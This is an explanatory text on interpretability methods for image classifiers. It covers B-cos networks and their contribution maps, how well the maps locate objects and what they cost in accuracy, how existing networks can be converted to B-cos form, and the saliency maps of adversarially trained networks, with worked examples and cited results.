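For a given input a, a layer of B-cos units multiplies a by a matrix W̃(a), whose rows are the unit-length weight vectors, each scaled by its own factor |cos(a, ŵ)|ᴮ⁻¹. A stack of L layers therefore collapses into a single matrix:

f(x) = W̃_L(a_L) ⋯ W̃₂(a₂) W̃₁(x) x = W(x)x

B-cos networks have no biases, so there is no bias remainder. Their layers don't need ReLUs because the cosine factor already makes them nonlinear. In most of the 2022 networks, each neuron computed two B-cos responses and passed on the larger one, which only selects a row of the matrix. Multiplying the row for a class by the image, pixel by pixel, gives a contribution map whose values add up to the class score.

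In a ReLU network this matrix is the gradient, but in a B-cos network with B > 1 it is not. For the unit with weights (0, 1) at the input (3, 4), the matrix row is 0.8 · (0, 1) = (0, 0.8), so the contribution map is (0, 3.2) and the first pixel appears irrelevant. The gradient of the same output is about (−0.38, 1.09). Its first entry is negative because raising the first pixel turns the input away from the weights, which lowers the cosine. Raising that pixel from 3 to 3.1 reduces the output from 3.20 to 3.16, which matches the gradient but not the zero change implied by the row.

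B-cos maps thus have score exactness but not small-change accuracy. They hold the cosine factors fixed, much as the exact map of a ReLU network holds the activation pattern fixed. But almost any change to the image changes the cosines, whereas the activation pattern stays constant under small enough changes.

Gradient×Input also adds up exactly to the score, here as −1.15 + 4.35 = 3.2, because doubling this unit's input doubles its output. An exact sum is therefore not unique to the B-cos map either. The row and the gradient are equal when the input and weights are perfectly aligned. With the weights (0.6, 0.8), for example, both are (0.6, 0.8).

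The 2022 networks contained no batch normalization. Böhle, Singh and colleagues later added normalization layers without biases, and extended the design to vision transformers by treating the attention weights as constants when computing the matrix. The pixel contribution maps are slightly less exact for transformers because they leave out the learned position embeddings added to the input.

Normalization also complicates the explanation of why the weights align. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, show that a batch normalization layer cancels any scaling of the responses before it, so the length of the weights no longer matters there. But the same mechanism can amplify the weak response of a poorly aligned unit, so the argument that weights align because outputs are limited no longer strictly holds. The maps of these networks still locate objects well, so the factor that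 favours aligned inputs may matter more than the limit on outputs.

### Finding one picture among nine

To test the maps, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele built 500 mosaics, each from nine ImageNet photographs of different classes. For each class in a mosaic, they measured what share of the positive attribution fell on the photograph of that class. In this test, which they called the grid pointing game, a uniform map would score 11 per cent.

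The contribution maps came close to a perfect score on every B-cos architecture tested. On the same networks, they beat Grad, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM and two methods that perturb the image. None of these methods did better on the ordinary versions of the networks. For a ResNet-18, Arya and colleagues report that the map W(x)x scored 21.4 per cent on the ordinary network and 87.4 per cent on the B-cos version.

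The test used only photographs that the network classified correctly and with high confidence, and assumed that the network judges each photograph in the mosaic more or less separately. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele also smoothed most maps over squares of 15 by 15 pixels, which meant that neighbouring positive and negative values could cancel. The results show that the maps separate classes by location, but not which details within a photograph the network used.

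The published pictures also depend on how the input is encoded and which pixels are shown. B-cos networks receive six colour values per pixel, the usual three and their complements, so black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and can contribute to a score. With the usual three values, black is (0, 0, 0) and Gradient×Input always gives it zero. The six values also allow the row of W(x) to be shown as a colour picture, which often looks like a cut-out of the object. However, the picture shows only pixels with a positive total contribution, so it leaves out evidence against the class.

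### What readable maps cost in accuracy

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele reported that B-cos versions of ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and Inception v3 were 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary networks, while the B-cos version of VGG-11 was 0.6 points more accurate. Longer training closed the gap for DenseNet-121. The extra calculations in B-cos networks made training and inference up to 60 per cent slower.

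On CIFAR-10, localisation kept improving as B increased, but accuracy peaked at 93.8 per cent with B = 1.25 and fell to 92.4 per cent with B = 2.5.

Training large networks from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Arya and colleagues looked for a way to convert existing ones. They observed that an ordinary network is a B-cos network with B = 1, weight vectors of any norm, and biases. The first step of the conversion adapts the network to take six colour values per pixel, three colours and their complements, without changing its output. After the usual normalization, the complement of a colour value s is −s, so the conversion gives s half of the old weight and its complement minus half. The ReLUs stay because max(0, z) chooses between two linear responses, one of which is always zero.

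Up to this point the network computes the same function as before, and its map is as hard to read as ever. Arya and colleagues then set B to 2 and all biases to zero, which does change the function, and trained the network further to recover its accuracy. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet images that each version classified correctly:

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
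|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| ViT-S, a small vision transformer | 74.4 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| ViT-L, a large one | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 |

Five of the twelve networks they converted became more accurate than the originals, though the additional training may account for some of that gain. The strongest original, the ResNet-50 with newer weights, lost 3.6 points, so conversion did not preserve the benefit of its longer, more elaborate training. Böhle, Singh and colleagues report more than 80 per cent accuracy for their best B-cos networks, which suggests that the design itself allows such accuracy.

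Arya and colleagues found that removing the biases from a ResNet-18 raised its map's score in the grid pointing game from 47.2 to 87.6 per cent, while the network's accuracy stayed almost the same.

Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The converted version classified images into new categories less accurately than the original but more accurately than an alternative built on a frozen B-cos network. Its map for the match between a whole image and a phrase spread widely over the image. To get sharp maps, they gave more weight to the parts of the last layer that best matched the phrase. The sharp maps therefore explain a different quantity from the network's own output.

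### Graphs and concepts

Groß and colleagues applied the design to graph networks, which classify structures such as molecules by passing information between connected nodes. If the nodes combine their neighbours' values by summing, the whole network still reduces to one matrix, and the score is exactly the sum of the nodes' contributions.

The evaluation used three datasets in which the nodes that determine the class are known. For each graph, it compared these relevant nodes with an equal number of top-ranked nodes. The score was the intersection over union, which is the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The B-cos networks scored 0.84, 0.96 and 0.91 on the three datasets, while the best competing methods scored 0.57, 0.83 and 0.63.

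The effect on accuracy varied by dataset. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on one chemical dataset and from 0.79 to 0.73 on another. On handwritten digits converted to graphs, it rose to 0.93, from 0.86 in one of the paper's comparisons and about 0.90 in another.

Groß and colleagues point out that agreement with the known nodes measures an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness. They consider an explanation faithful if its contributions add up exactly to the score. But for the two-pixel unit above, at least two sets of contributions do so while assigning different values to the first pixel, so an exact sum shows only that the total is correct.

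A contribution map also doesn't show what the network recognised at the places it marks. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues add a layer that rewrites the features of a B-cos network as a small number of active "concepts", such as a wheel or the colour yellow. The rest of the network uses only these concepts. The class score then equals the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation equals a sum over pixels. In one photograph of a school bus, yellow contributed 4.3 per cent of the score.

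### Aligned weights and rules that align

B-cos maps look good because they resemble the input. Guided Backpropagation maps also resemble the input, because of their backward rule, so this resemblance is not evidence that a B-cos map is faithful.

In a B-cos network, though, alignment directly affects a class's score, which is the length of the class's row times the length of the image times the cosine of the angle between them. If two rows have the same length, the one better aligned with the image gives the higher score. Guided Backpropagation does not link its map to the score in this way. In the three-unit ReLU network, it gave both classes the same map although their scores differed.

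This link still allows a B-cos map to redraw the image. For example, the eight evenly spaced filters from the discussion of Guided Backpropagation can be made into B-cos units with B = 2, followed by an output unit whose weights match their responses to the input (1, 0). For that input, the collapsed row is (1.73, 0), which points exactly along the input even though nobody trained the eight filters. But for the input (0, 1), the same output unit gives a score of zero and a row of (0, 0), so the network redraws only inputs that its output unit responds to.

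The mosaic results agree with this. A method that redrew everything would spread its attribution over all nine photographs and score about 11 per cent, whereas B-cos maps concentrate on the photograph of the target class. In the comparison by Arya and colleagues, the maps of the converted networks also clearly beat Guided Backpropagation applied to the ordinary networks. Within the right photograph, however, a B-cos map may still show more of the object than the decision depended on.

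Nobody seems to have published the parameter randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues for B-cos maps. The algebra suggests that the maps would pass. If we replace the output weights in the example with random ones, positive and negative signals are equally likely, so no copy of the input builds up on average, just as with the plain gradient. The contribution map might still keep the outlines of the photograph, because it is a product with the input, and the colour picture hides negative values. A useful test would therefore check the signed rows of W(x), the contribution maps and the colour pictures separately.

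### Gradients of adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training keeps the ReLU network and its gradient but changes how the network learns. For each training image x with label y, an attacker searches for the small change δ that increases the error L the most, and training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce that error:

minimise over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), with no pixel changed by more than ε

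The gradients of networks trained in this way look much more like the objects in the picture. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta describe two earlier explanations of this resemblance and add their own.

Ilyas and colleagues call a feature fragile if an imperceptible change to the image can reverse which class it indicates. Ordinary networks use fragile features because they help with classification. Adversarial training makes these features useless, so the network has to rely on features that people can see, and its gradient highlights those.

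Etmann and colleagues instead connect robustness to alignment with the input. The connection is easy to derive for two classes in a network without biases. Let g be the gradient of the difference between the two scores. If no unit switches on the way, the distance from the image to the decision boundary is

|g·x| / ‖g‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, g)|

The length of the image is fixed, so the boundary can move further away only if the gradient aligns more closely with the image. In the three-unit network at (2, 1), g is (1.5, −1.5), the cosine is 0.32 and the boundary is 0.71 away. A gradient along (2, 1) would put the boundary 2.24 away. The right-hand side is also the size of a linear response to x when the weights have length 1, so adversarial training and B-cos units reward the same quantity in different ways.

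Wang, Fredrikson and Datta attribute the change to smoother decision boundaries, which bring the gradient closer to the normal of the nearest boundary. They tested whether maps locate the object better when the gradient is closer to that normal. The correlations with four measures of localisation were 0.40, 0.46, −0.19 and 0.07, so the evidence is mixed. The explanations are compatible, since a network that does not use fragile features could well have smoother and more distant boundaries.

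If a gradient aligns with the image because robustness requires it, its likeness to the object is again weak evidence of which details mattered. The best evidence that these gradients can show more than the outline comes from Shah and colleagues' experiment on artificial data, where only the adversarially trained network's gradient singled out the relevant number.

### More stable maps and less stable ratios

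Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured how adversarial training affects Grad and Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives their results for Grad, with the ordinary network first and the adversarially trained one second. A higher Gini index means that fewer pixels hold most of the attribution. Lower values of relative output stability are better.

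| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal images (%) | 89.9 → 79.9 | 90.9 → 80.5 | 96.3 → 70.8 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 9.5 → 67.7 | 4.8 → 54.3 | 1.6 → 12.2 |
| Gini index | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Relative output stability | 11.03 → 13.12 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 2.74 → 2.88 |

The maps became sparser, and they changed less, as measured by SSIM, under random image noise that left the prediction unchanged. But relative output stability worsened on all three datasets. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations of robust networks can change even when the scores hardly do.

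This measure can rise even when the map becomes more stable, because it divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores, which adversarial training aims to keep steady. If the map changes half as much as before and the scores change a quarter as much, the ratio doubles. The SSIM results suggest that something like this may have happened.

Bhusal and colleagues then added a layer that blurs the network's early features. This lowered the ratio for Grad to 11.77, 2.54 and 2.77, still slightly worse than for the ordinary networks. Their theoretical argument for smoothing uses the curvature of the activation function to bound how much the map changes, so it does not cover ReLUs, whose slope jumps at zero.

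Adversarial training barely changed removal accuracy, where higher is better. Grad's score went from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and stayed at 0.13 on ImageNette. The sparser maps were therefore not clearly better at identifying the pixels that matter to the networks they came from.

Bhusal and colleagues showed Grad maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 with maps from the ordinary networks, 3.08 with maps from the adversarially trained ones and 3.14 when the network also had the blurring layer. Both adversarially trained versions made about twice as many errors on normal images as the ordinary networks, so a clearer map can raise trust in a less accurate classifier.

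The loss of 10 percentage points or more is far larger than the loss for B-cos networks, but its size depends on the strength of the attack the network has to withstand. The attack on CIFAR-10 could change each pixel by a tenth of the full range. The drop of 25.5 points on ImageNette may be untypical for another reason, since each step of the attack was twice as large as the total change allowed.

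### A readable map of a different network

None of these results makes the map of the original network more faithful or easier to read. The ordinary ResNet-50 with newer weights and its converted version differ in accuracy by 3.6 points, so they disagree on at least 3.6 per cent of the test images. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks disagree on at least 25.5 per cent of the test images in ImageNette.

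Two networks that agree on the label may still rely on different features. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, adversarial training produces clear gradients because it removes features that the ordinary network uses. Using the robust network's map to explain the ordinary network would then hide those features. Someone checking whether a classifier relies on a watermark or a background texture could therefore miss that dependence.

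A hospital that can still choose its network could deploy the B-cos network, whose map would then account for the scores that doctors receive. Whether that is worth losing a point or two of accuracy depends on what the map is for. Doctors who want to know how a small change to the scan would affect the score still need the gradient.
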